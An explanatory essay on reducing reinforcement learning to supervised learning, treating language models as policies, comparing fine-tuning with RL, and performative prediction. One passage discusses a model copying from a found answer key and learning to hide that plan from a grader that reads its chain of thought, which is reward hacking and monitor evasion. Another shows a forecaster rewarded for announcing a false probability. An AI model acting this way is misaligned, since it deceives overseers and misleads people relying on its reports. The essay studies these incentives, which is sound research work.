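Converting a reinforcement-learning task into a supervised one would be very useful, since supervised learning is usually easier. Barto and Dietterich argue that no general method exists for this, partly because in a task with many steps, the learner's own mistakes change the situations it faces.

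One example is a program that learns to steer a car by copying an expert. The training data contain only positions that a good driver gets into. Sooner or later the program makes a mistake and puts two wheels off the road, and it may not have learned how to recover because the expert never demonstrated that position. If the program makes ten decisions per second and each has an independent 0.01% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in an hour (36,000 decisions) is about 97%. The 1991 ALVINN driving project tried to address this by generating artificial examples, including some in which the car was far off the road. Making these examples required people who already knew what the car should do there.

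Langford and Zadrozny (2005), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning Performance to Classification Performance*, nevertheless found an exact connection between the two kinds of learning. They divide a task of T steps into T classification problems, one for each step. Each classifier has to choose the action with the highest expected total reward, given that the earlier classifiers have already acted and assuming perfect choices on all later steps. A classifier's *regret* is the expected reward the agent loses by using it for that one step instead of choosing perfectly. The regret of the whole policy is the sum of these T regrets.

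Suppose that perfect choices over three steps earn 10. If the agent uses a learned classifier for the first step and makes perfect choices afterwards, it earns 9. With learned classifiers for the first two steps it earns 8.5, and with all three it earns 6. The three classifiers' regrets are therefore 1, 0.5 and 2.5, which add up to the policy's total regret of 4. This argument works even if the environment isn't Markov and the agent can't observe its state.

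They also reduce each choice to a series of yes-or-no questions and bound the policy's regret in terms of the classifiers' excess errors on those questions. The bound depends on the square root of these errors, so making it ten times smaller requires 100 times fewer excess errors, all else being equal.

But the classifiers need training examples, and the correct label for the first step is the action that would turn out best if every later choice were perfect. Finding that action is most of the original problem. Suppose the filter's owner complains on Friday that she missed a delivery, after the filter has made 300 choices that week. Her complaint doesn't show which of them caused the problem. This is the *credit-assignment problem*, and because it remains, Langford and Zadrozny say explicitly that they do not claim that reinforcement learning is classification.

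One solution is to ask a human expert who knows the best actions. For a task with T steps, the expert has to guide the agent through the remaining steps in each of T problems, so the number of decisions is proportional to the number of examples per step times the number of actions times T². With 100 examples per step, three actions and 50 steps, that is 100 × 3 × 50² = 750,000 decisions, up to a constant factor. A simulator can do some of this work if one exists.

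### Making labels out of experience

Other methods create labels from what the agent has already done. The simplest is to keep the successes and treat them as correct examples. When a filter guesses at random among 1,000 folders, only about one guess in 1,000 is kept, but discarding the rest loses little of the available information. Successes account for 0.0100 of the 0.0114 bits that an average reward carries. With three folders, they account for only 0.53 of 0.92 bits, because a wrong guess is then quite informative.

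Keeping only successes can also favour a lucky action over a better one. Suppose one action always earns 2, while another earns 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, so it earns 1 on average. If the builders keep only the attempts that earned more than 2, every remaining example shows the worse action.

A method can also relabel failures. If a robot sets out for the kitchen and ends up in the hall, its movements are a good example of how to reach the hall. Relabeling helps when the robot may later have to go to the hall, but it doesn't help the filter, because putting a hospital letter in the promotions folder doesn't show how to file any message correctly.

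*Temporal-difference learning* makes labels from the learner's own estimates. Suppose a learner estimates that the return from its current state will be −3. It acts, receives a reward of −1, and reaches a state from which it expects −5. With a discount rate of 0.9, its new estimate of the return from the first state would be −1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −5.5, so it adjusts the old estimate from −3 towards −5.5. In chess, this lets it judge mid-game positions without waiting for the result. Many supervised algorithms still work on this kind of data, but Barto and Dietterich don't count it as true supervised learning, because no teacher supplies the labels and the states in the training data depend on the learner's current policy.

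*The New Associationism* uses the term "supervised learning" more broadly. It treats temporal-difference learning as a supervised problem inside a reinforcement-learning one, and considers a method of image generation similarly ingenious. Developers add random noise to real images and train a network to predict the noise. They don't need to collect labels, since they already know what noise they added. But the paper also calls it trivial that any learning problem can, in principle, be framed as supervised learning, because any problem can be given some signal for evaluating outputs.

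Supervised learning and reinforcement learning can therefore each be described as a kind of the other, so these descriptions don't show that either is more fundamental. (This doesn't contradict Barto and Dietterich, who define supervised learning more narrowly.) Nor are the descriptions evidence about which problems are easy. For *The New Associationism*, what matters is whether the signal is precise and tractable enough for a system to learn from it, and that has to be established for each task.

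### Is exploring harder than predicting?

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) prove in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* that, if a certain cryptographic assumption is true, reinforcement learning would be hard in some environments even if supervised learning were always easy.

In a *block Markov decision process*, the agent sees complicated observations, but the world has only a few underlying states. For example, a filter might see millions of different messages when all that matters for the future is whether a thief controls the sender's account. A decoding function maps each observation to its underlying state. The agent knows only that this function belongs to a class Φ.

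The supervised problem is regression. The learner receives observations labeled 0 or 1, where the probability of a 1 depends only on the underlying state, and has to predict that probability for new observations. The reinforcement-learning problem is exploration without rewards. The agent has to find a set of policies that reach each underlying state reasonably often compared with the best any policy could do.

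Neither problem requires an unreasonable amount of data, so the difference is in computing time. For any constant C, there is a family of these environments in which exploration takes longer than regression by a factor of at least

(H × A × S × log|Φ|)^C

where H is the number of steps in an episode, A the number of actions, S the number of underlying states, and |Φ| the number of possible decoding functions. If the expression in brackets is 1,000 and C is 3, the factor is a billion.

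The proof uses a problem called *learning parities with noise*, in which the goal is to find a secret string of bits from samples. Each sample lists some random positions in the string and gives an answer, which is 1 if the secret has an odd number of 1s in those positions and 0 otherwise. Noise flips the answer with probability ½ − δ. Without noise, solving linear equations would reveal the secret. The proof assumes that, as δ shrinks, the time needed to find the secret grows faster than any fixed power of 1/δ.

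In a simplified version of the construction, each observation contains one of these noisy answers, flipped again if the underlying state is 1, and an encrypted copy of the state, so that the observation still determines the state. A supervised learner with perfect labels can undo the second flip, which leaves answers that are wrong 49% of the time when δ = 0.01. The exploring agent has no labels. It sees two observations per episode with related states, and can cancel out the states only by combining the two answers, which also combines their noise. The combined answer is wrong with probability ½ − 2δ², or 49.98%. Its advantage over a coin toss is 0.02 percentage points instead of 1, which makes the secret much harder to recover.

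The theorem is narrower than the paper's title. Regression has to be easy only on data that a policy could have produced in one of the family's environments, and those environments are artificial. The theorem does not establish whether natural environments hide their states in a comparable way.

Golowich and colleagues also consider agents that do receive rewards and can use a device that solves regression problems. Under a different cryptographic assumption, there are environments in which such an agent needs either exponentially accurate answers from the device or an exponentially long time. In these environments, all fixed sequences of actions lead to the underlying states with the same probabilities. The agent therefore can't produce the useful labels that the device needs by comparing the results of different actions. Langford and Zadrozny's reduction has the same gap, since it also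 assumes that good training examples are available.

Rewriting an ordinary supervised task as reinforcement learning need not make it intractable. If a filter's choices don't affect later mail, each message is a separate one-step task. Golowich and colleagues note that the one-step problem is computationally equivalent to regression, because an agent that acts at random already explores everything. This kind of equivalence ignores polynomial factors, so it would still hold if learning 1,000 folders took 1,000 times as many messages, although that increase would matter in practice. Reinforcement learning also reduces to regression if the agent starts with data that already cover the environment well, or if its actions have no random effects on the underlying state. The extra difficulty arises when an agent has to act well for many steps to reach the situations it needs to learn about.

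In *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, Rohatgi and Foster (2025) study a supervised problem called *two-context regression*. Each example contains two observations, and the probability of the label depends on both underlying states. An agent can make such examples itself, for instance by labeling a pair 1 if the second observation followed the first and 0 if it came from another episode. They prove that a solver for two-context regression makes efficient exploration possible in block Markov decision processes, and that an efficient explorer could be used to solve two-context regression. Both results assume a mild condition on the class of decoding functions.

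Under the same condition, ordinary regression is enough if the agent can return to any observation it has already seen, as some simulators allow. In a broader class of environments, low-rank Markov decision processes, cryptographic evidence suggests that the corresponding form of regression is insufficient even if the agent can do this. Whether reinforcement learning reduces to supervised learning therefore depends on which supervised problem can be solved, the kind of environment, and whether the agent can return to earlier observations.

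### When the new task is too easy

Rewriting can also replace a hard task with an easier one that only resembles it. *Linear temporal logic* is a formal language for requirements on sequences of events, such as "always avoid obstacles and eventually reach every target". A policy's score is the probability that an endless run meets the requirement. Developers often add an automaton that tracks progress towards the requirement, and attach rewards to its steps, because most learning algorithms need rewards.

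Suppose a filter must never lose a hospital letter. Its builders give it a reward of 1 per step until it loses one and 0 from then on, with a discount rate of 0.99. Filter A never loses a letter, and its return is 100. Filter B has a one-in-a-million chance of losing a letter at each step, and its return is about 99.99. B is almost as good as A by return, but it is certain to lose a letter eventually, so its probability of meeting the requirement is 0, while A's is 1.

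A discount rate of 0.99999 would make B's return about 9% lower than A's. But to choose a suitable rate, the builders need to know roughly how small the risk might be. For any fixed rate below 1, a small enough risk hardly affects the return but still makes failure certain eventually.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) show in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that some requirements can't be reliably replaced by discounted rewards when the environment's probabilities are unknown and the agent can only sample from it. Under these conditions, no general method for translating requirements like "never lose a letter" or "eventually reach the goal" into discounted rewards can guarantee that nearly optimal policies for the reward are also nearly optimal for the requirement. They also prove that if the environment has to stay the same, some temporal-logic requirements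 can't be translated exactly into discounted rewards, even when an automaton keeps track of past events.

The difference also affects which guarantees an algorithm can have. For discounted rewards, some algorithms will, with high probability, produce a clearly suboptimal policy only a limited number of times. The limit depends on the size of the problem and the required accuracy, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities. Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have this guarantee for safety requirements. An agent needs on the order of a million steps to notice filter B's flaw, and would need a billion if the risk were one in a billion, so no limit that ignores the probabilities can cover every risk. If the builders train the filter on discounted reward, they get a guarantee, but it applies to a task in which such risks hardly matter.

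Some methods offer guarantees when certain facts about the environment's probabilities are known, and others consider only a fixed number of steps. If the owner cares only about the next 1,000 messages, filter B has about a 0.1% chance of losing a letter, so the two filters are almost equally good.

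## Is a language model a policy?

A language model reads a text and gives a probability to each *token* (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. These probabilities are already a policy π(a|z), where z is the text so far and a is the next token. Developers usually train the model in stages. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict the tokens of a huge collection of text. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and receives rewards for them. Every stage adjusts the same function π, so the word "policy" fits the model equally well after each one. People disagree more about what counts as an action and whether a model that has only learned to predict text has a goal.

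### Tokens or whole answers

Suppose a user asks a model to multiply 17 by 24. In the *token-level* formulation, the state is the question plus whatever the model has written so far, and each action adds one token to the text. In the *answer-level* formulation, the state is the question and the entire answer is a single action. The chain rule connects the two:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

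where x is the question and y₁, y₂, y₃ are the tokens of the answer y. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the answer has a probability of 0.1. When the only reward arrives at the end and there is no discounting, both formulations also give the same gradient, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

The token-level and answer-level formulations differ in what a developer can see and control. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ answers of ten tokens, so nobody can list all the actions at the answer level. At the token level, a developer can list the probability of each token at every step, find where an answer went wrong, and reward or penalise single steps. The developer can also see how a model's early mistakes become part of its later states, as happened with the program that learned to steer a car.

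The answer level suits tasks in which only a complete answer can be scored. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) treats everything the model writes in one turn as one action, which a checking program then scores. If the model gets another try, the new state includes its earlier attempts and the checker's comments.

The choice matters most for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Let c be the reasoning and y the final answer. At the token level, every token of c is an action. If only the final answer counts as the action, the policy is

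π(y|x) = Σ π(c|x) π(y|x, c)

where the sum runs over every possible reasoning text, so c no longer appears in the result. Suppose a model taking a maths test has found the answer key. It works through 70% of the questions honestly and gets 90% of those right, and it copies the other 30% from the key. It is right with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.93. An honest model that gets 93% right, with the same kinds of errors, has exactly the same answer-level policy.

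Scoring only the final answer y still changes the reasoning c, because the gradient passes through every token of c that led to y. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, and copying earns 1 on average while honest work earns 0.9, training makes copying more common.

A developer could let the grader read c and penalise any plan to copy the key. The model could then avoid the penalty by giving up copying or by copying without writing the plan down, and would get the same reward either way. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026 recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that models don't learn to evade monitors that read it. In effect, the grader uses a formulation that omits the reasoning, while the monitor uses the token-level one. The guidelines also advise developers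 to penalise models that exploit their tests. Graders would have to detect this from other evidence, such as the commands a model runs.

OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning (or "chain of thought", CoT) during some of the training of recent models. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of whether this mistake had made the models harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at current frontier scales does not appear to meaningfully reduce monitorability. That is the company's own measurement of current training, and larger runs could turn out differently. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now evaluates monitorability during training as well as before release.

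### Copying an answer as a reward

Supervised fine-tuning seems far removed from trial and error, because a person or another model supplies the answer y* that the model should copy. Each update changes the weights in the direction that increases log π(y*|x) fastest, written ∇ log π(y*|x). Many reinforcement-learning methods instead follow the *policy gradient*, the direction that increases the expected reward fastest:

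Σ π(y|x) r(y) ∇ log π(y|x)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Now set r(y) to 1/π(y*|x) for the demonstrated answer and to 0 for all others. Only the term for y* remains, its probability cancels, and the result is ∇ log π(y*|x).

Training a model to copy an answer therefore has the same gradient as giving a reward of 1/π(y*|x) for that answer and zero for any other. The reward is 100 if the model currently gives the answer a probability of 0.01, and 2 if the probability is 0.5. At a probability of 0.01, a model learning by trial and error would produce the answer on average once in 100 attempts, and the reward of 100 exactly makes up for that.

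The identity holds for one update at a time, because each update changes π(y*|x) and therefore the weight. An ordinary reward depends on what the agent did, not on how likely it was to do it. A real trial-and-error learner would also have to write y* before it received any reward, whereas a demonstration supplies y* from the start. If y* has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003, and the learner would need about 38,000 attempts on average to write it once.

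Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use the identity in *On the Generalization of SFT* to explain why fine-tuned models often do badly on unfamiliar problems. The weights are largest for the answers to which the model gives the lowest probability. The researchers think this makes training unstable and leads the model to overfit those answers. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, multiplies the loss by the model's current probability of the answer, treated as a constant, which cancels the weight. They apply it to each token separately because the probability of a whole answer is usually tiny.

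They trained five models on 100,000 worked maths solutions and tested them on five sets of maths problems. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, averaged over 16 runs.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Dynamic Fine-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
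| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

On a set of olympiad problems, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the smaller Qwen model's accuracy from 15.88% to 12.63%, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning raised it to 27.08%.

This is good evidence for using the new weighting in maths, but it doesn't show that the old weighting is a mistake everywhere. Because p ∇ log p = ∇p, Dynamic Fine-Tuning in effect maximises the probability of each demonstrated token instead of its logarithm, which is the score that the spam filter maximised by reporting complete certainty. It also learns slowly from tokens to which the model gives a low probability. If a demonstration contains a name with a probability of 0.001, the update for that token is 1,000 times smaller than in ordinary fine-tuning. This may do no harm when the unlikely tokens are quirks of wording, but it would be a serious drawback if they were the new facts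 that the training was supposed to teach.

### Predicting text for reward

The imitation identity redescribes fine-tuning without changing what the model does. Two methods from 2025 do change the task of predicting ordinary text, by letting the model reason before it predicts the next token.

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong et al., 2025), the model writes some reasoning and then guesses how the text continues. The reward is 1 if the guess exactly matches the start of the real continuation and stops at the end of a token, and 0 otherwise. The model writes eight responses for each position in the text, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct guesses more likely. The text came from 4,428 competition maths problems with their solutions, and a small model first filtered out tokens that were easy to predict.

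On held-out text, the trained model predicted 45.1% of tokens correctly in the easiest of three groups and 23.8% in the hardest. The starting model scored 41.6% and 20.4% when it predicted directly, but only 3.3% and 1.4% when it had to reason first. The fair comparison is therefore with direct prediction, which the trained model beat by about 3.5 points in both groups. The method also helped with later training. After further reinforcement learning on 256 questions, the trained model scored 58.3% on a separate test, and the starting model scored 52.7% after the same training. A third model, trained on the same maths text with ordinary next-token prediction, fell to 10.7% and recovered only to 13.0% after the reinforcement learning.

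All of these models had 14 billion parameters and were built from one that had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger model. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning could replace ordinary pretraining from the start. Doing so would also take a great deal of compute. At 256 positions per step, 1,000 steps cover 256,000 positions, and the model must write at least eight responses for each, while ordinary pretraining covers trillions of tokens.

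Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, criticise the reliance on an existing reasoning model and on right-or-wrong rewards. In their method, the model writes a thought c and then gives a probability to every possible next token. The reward is

r(c) = log p(x_t | context, c) − log p̄(x_t | context)

where x_t is the token that really comes next, and p̄ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without the thought. If the thought raises the probability of the real token from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the reward is about −0.69. Averaged over the tokens that could really come next, the reward equals the reduction in the standard pretraining loss that the thought brings about. Only the thought counts as the action here, while the prediction remains a full distribution with a logarithmic score. The method therefore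 avoids the loss of calibration that comes from rewarding a single guess.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested this method on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had no earlier reasoning training of this kind, using a billion tokens of input. The model's average on maths and science tests rose from 30.3 to 36.0, while ordinary next-token training on the same tokens raised it only to 30.9. Most of that difference came from science, where ordinary training lowered the average from 34.5 to 32.0 and the new method raised it to 39.7. In maths, the two methods finished only one point apart. Writing thoughts takes extra computing, but the researchers report that their method stayed ahead even when ordinary training used 35 times as much data to match the amount of computing.

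They describe the gains as compounding when all the models receive the same further training, but the lead over ordinary next-token training shrank from 5.2 points to 2.6. That is still a useful result, because the remaining lead survives both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning would add nothing to plain next-token prediction, because the training text already supplies a label for every token. It becomes useful when the model must also produce thoughts, which have no labels.

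### Two kinds of training, one starting model

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can start from the same network. When they do, the set of possible policies is the same for both, and the results can differ only in which of those policies training produces.

Chu and colleagues trained models with 11 billion parameters on one version of a task and tested them on another. In a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. During training the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, but in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. The table shows the percentage of card games solved and of navigation steps correct under the changed rules.

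| Task | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, shown in images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, shown in images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is too steep for a model that had only become slightly worse at navigating, so it was probably still giving compass directions. The reinforcement learning also benefited from some earlier supervised fine-tuning, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to stabilise the format of the model's answers.

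Several later papers dispute the widely repeated claim in Chu and colleagues' title. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trace much of supervised fine-tuning's failure to generalize to training data in which the instructions never change. A model trained on only one rule can fit the data without using the instructions that state it. When the researchers varied the instructions and included written-out reasoning in the examples, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on their tests. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues' supervised examples contained no long reasoning.

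Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning also train on very different amounts of data. In reinforcement learning, a model that answers each question eight times on each of ten passes, and is right half the time, learns from 40 correct answers per question, whereas a supervised dataset often has just one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, gave both methods equal numbers of correct answers, which greatly improved how well supervised fine-tuning generalised. When they matched the total number of attempts instead, supervised fine-tuning did as well as reinforcement learning, and with a careful mixture of data sources it did better. The original result therefore holds for a common way of fine-tuning a model, but not for the two methods in general.

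Developers often use the two methods in sequence, but several papers claimed better results from mixing them. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that some of those gains came from bugs in the training framework, and that the simple sequence did best once researchers had fixed the bugs.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much a model forgets when it learns a new task through reinforcement learning and through supervised fine-tuning. They trained a language model with three billion parameters on maths, science questions and tool use, and a larger model on a robot task, producing dozens of versions with each method. Among versions that had learned the new task equally well, reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated tests nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially.

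They explain this by how far each method moves the policy. Suppose a model gives two right answers, A and B, probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and a wrong answer, C, a probability of 0.5. Any policy that never gives C is perfect. A model that samples its own answers and learns from its successes will tend to keep the original ratio of A to B, ending with 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. A supervised dataset might contain only B, and training on it pushes the probability of B to 1. The usual measure of the distance between two policies is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, Σ π ln(π/π₀), where π₀ is the original policy. The divergence is ln 2, or 0.69, for the first outcome and ln 10, or 2.30, for the second.

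Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the policy gradient converges to the perfect policy with the smallest divergence from the starting point. The proof needs simplifying conditions that a neural network may not meet, so the experiments carry more weight. In a small image task, the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method they used. For the language models it was 71%. (These figures are for the divergence with the two policies swapped, which predicted forgetting slightly better than the version in the theorem.)

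Shenfeld and colleagues ran two further tests to narrow down the cause. Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in using the model's own answers and in penalising wrong ones, so they tested every combination of these two features. With or without penalties, models trained on their own answers forgot little, and those trained on outside answers forgot more. In the small image task, they also calculated the set of labels that would change the policy least, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

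If a model samples an answer and is trained to copy it only if it is right, the average update is Σ π(y|x) r(y) ∇ log π(y|x), where r is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. This is the policy gradient, so supervised fine-tuning on a model's own freshly sampled correct answers is a form of reinforcement learning. To predict what a model will forget, it is more useful to know who wrote the training answers than what the method is called. Shenfeld and colleagues caution that they don't know whether this holds for the largest models.

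### Does a text predictor have a goal?

Sutton thinks that a model trained only to predict text has no goal. In a 2025 interview with Patel (*Richard Sutton*), he argues that such a model learns what a person would say, not what will happen. The training data contain examples of what to do in each situation, but nothing in the model's normal use reveals whether it did the right thing. When Patel suggests that the model's goal is to predict the next token, Sutton replies that this isn't a goal, because its predictions don't affect which tokens arrive.

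Patel describes next-token training as a kind of reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, in which the model predicts a token and then receives the actual one. This is mathematically correct, since Hutter's agent also earned rewards for predictions that influenced nothing. But it doesn't refute Sutton. Even if every goal can be written as a reward, some rewards may not describe goals. Sutton also requires that an agent with a goal be able to affect what happens to it.

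Whether a language model meets that requirement depends on its environment. In pretraining, the next token always comes from the training text, whatever the model predicted. In use, the model's own token is added to the text, and a model that controls a computer can delete a file with a few tokens. The function π can be the same in both cases, but Sutton's remark is true only of pretraining. He also allows that a model trained to solve maths problems has, in some way, been given the goal of finding a proof.

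Sutton and Patel also disagree about whether a model can be surprised. Sutton argues that an unexpected reply changes nothing in the model. Patel points out that a model working on a problem may notice that its approach is wrong and start again. Both can be right, because new text in the conversation can change what the model does next without changing its weights.

Some writers on AI safety describe a pretrained model as a *simulator*. A physics engine can simulate a falling stone or a bridge without being either, and on this view a language model can continue the text of a lawyer or a liar without having the aims of either one. A simple version of the idea is a mixture of policies:

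π(a|h) = Σ P(i|h) π_i(a|h)

where i runs over kinds of writer, π_i is the policy of a writer of kind i, and P(i|h) is the probability that such a writer produced the text h. Suppose a letter is equally likely to come from an honest lender or a swindler, and that lenders mention the interest rate with probability 0.8 and swindlers with probability 0.2. The model mentions it with probability 0.5. If it does, the probability of an honest lender rises to 0.8, and the rest of the letter will probably be honest too. The model has treated a word that it chose at random as evidence about who is writing, which is the inference that Ortega and Braun's learner must avoid. For keeping a character consistent, though, it is exactly what the model needs to do.

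A third description is that predicting text amounts to imitating agents. People write with aims in mind, so a model that predicts a chess player's moves well has to choose good moves, and it may acquire some of the player's purposefulness as well as the skill. Patel holds a similar view. He thinks imitation gives a model reasonable first attempts, which reinforcement learning can then improve. Sutton objects that first attempts are useful knowledge only if something defines a right action, and he sees no such definition in text prediction. A reader's comment under *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* argues instead that a system which only minimises its prediction errors still becomes intelligent without any reward. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton still puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence.

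All three descriptions are compatible with the same next-token probabilities, so we can't choose between them from a few sample answers. Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make the choice easier. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that ideal training with a right-or-wrong reward gives the original policy restricted to right answers. Someone who calls the result an agent that maximises reward will expect the same behaviour on the training task as someone who calls it a simulator that now plays only characters who answer correctly.

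A researcher could test whether a pretrained language model has an aim of its own by giving it the openings of many documents whose writers want incompatible things, such as higher and lower rents. If the model is a simulator, each continuation should reflect what that document's writer wants. If the same preference appeared in every continuation, even where it made the text less like anything those writers would produce, the model would seem to have an aim of its own. Repeating the test after reinforcement learning would show whether the reward had created such an aim, and whether the aim extended beyond the training task, as some misbehaviour learned from exploiting graders does.

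Testing a language model on text without a purposeful author, such as a log of temperature readings, might distinguish simulation from the imitation of agents. A simulator with enough data should continue the log as faithfully as it continues a letter. A model that had mainly learned to imitate agents might instead steer the numbers towards a tidy or interesting outcome.

Testing Sutton's claim about what models know requires cases where people commonly predict the wrong outcome. The researcher could run new physical experiments of this kind, so that the results aren't in the training data, and ask the model to continue the instrument's log rather than an observer's opinion. A model that had learned only what people say should repeat the common mistake. If the model instead predicted the readings correctly, Sutton would have to give up his claim that models learn nothing about the world from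 text, but he could still deny that the model has a goal.

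## Does the rewritten task reward influence over future data?

In pretraining, a language model can't affect the text it has to predict, but many other learners do affect their data. For example, a published forecast of a fuel shortage can lead drivers to rush out and buy fuel.

Whether a learner can gain from influencing future data depends on how its builders calculate the reward. If they score it on data they already have, its outputs can't change that data. If they add up the rewards that arrive after it acts, the total includes every effect of its outputs on later data. The notation π(a|z) doesn't show which calculation they use, because the same policy can appear with either one.

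### A forecast that changes its outcome

Every week, a newspaper's program publishes a probability θ that local petrol stations will run out of fuel. Some readers fill their tanks in response, so the true probability of a shortage is 0.2 + 0.5θ. The program's loss is the squared error, which is (1 − θ)² if there is a shortage and θ² if there isn't.

The usual way to train such a program is to fit it to past weeks. If shortages have been happening with probability q, a forecast φ has an expected loss on those weeks of

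q(1 − φ)² + (1 − q)φ² = q(1 − q) + (φ − q)²

which is lowest at φ = q. A newspaper that starts by announcing 0 will see shortages in 20% of weeks, so it retrains the program and announces 0.2. Shortages then rise to 30%, and the following forecasts are 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375. The distance to 0.4 halves each time. At 0.4 the process stops, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. This forecast is correct, and its expected loss is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

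A program that maximises its return would instead minimise the loss it receives after the announcement, when q is itself 0.2 + 0.5θ. The left side of the formula, with φ = θ, simplifies to q − 2qθ + θ². Substituting for q gives

0.2 + 0.5θ − 0.4θ − θ² + θ² = 0.2 + 0.1θ

The expected loss is lowest at θ = 0, where it is 0.20. The program does best by announcing that a shortage is impossible, although one happens in a fifth of weeks.

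| Forecast θ | True probability q | Unavoidable loss, q(1 − q) | Loss from the forecast's error, (θ − q)² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The false forecast costs the program 0.04 in accuracy, but it gains 0.08 because rare shortages are easier to predict.

Here, the retrained program causes more shortages than the program with an incentive to influence events. Retraining doubles the frequency of shortages from 20% to 40%, even though it never takes the program's influence into account. A reader who wants accurate forecasts would still prefer the retrained program, though a driver who wants fuel might prefer the other one.

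### Stable points and optimal points

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies *performative* predictions, which influence what they predict. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on the data that results from using the first model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data that results from its own use. In the fuel example, 0.4 is stable and 0 is optimal. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, confirms that in general neither property implies the other.

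The optimal forecast can also be higher than the true probability. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a program predicts the toss of a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With one choice of numbers, the stable forecast for heads is 0.722, which matches the true probability. The optimal forecast is 0.75, even though the true probability is then 0.725, because overstating the bias makes the coin more predictable.

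"Performative Prediction" proves that repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the loss function is smooth and curved enough and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. Under similar conditions, all stable and optimal points are close together. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. For example, suppose the city sent extra fuel whenever the forecast was high, so that a forecast of θ made the probability of a shortage 1 − θ. A program that started at 0.2 would then alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever as it was retrained.

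Researchers disagree about whether to aim for the stable point or the optimal one. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that stable models can have a much higher loss than optimal ones, and develop methods to find the optimum directly. Aiming for the optimum makes sense if the loss measures everything the builders care about, but the newspaper also wants its forecasts to be true. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) treat the stable forecast as the honest one, since it matches the forecaster's beliefs after the announcement.

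Rewarding honesty is then harder than it was for the spam filter. The earlier proof that the logarithmic score rewards a truthful report depended on the report not changing the true probabilities. In the fuel example, the logarithmic score rules out a forecast of 0, but the best report is about 0.18, and the true probability is then about 0.29. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for any score that normally rewards honesty, there are cases in which the only correct forecast isn't the best one to report. With two possible outcomes and a limit on the forecaster's influence, they can design scores whose best reports are as close to correct as they like. They prove that this is impossible with three or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, proposes another solution for two outcomes, in a model that includes audits of the forecaster.

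A correct forecast can still cause harm. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which a newspaper's forecast affects the probability of a bank run. If the newspaper announces a probability of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, the actual probability becomes the number announced. All three forecasts are honest, but the bank's customers would much prefer 0.1.

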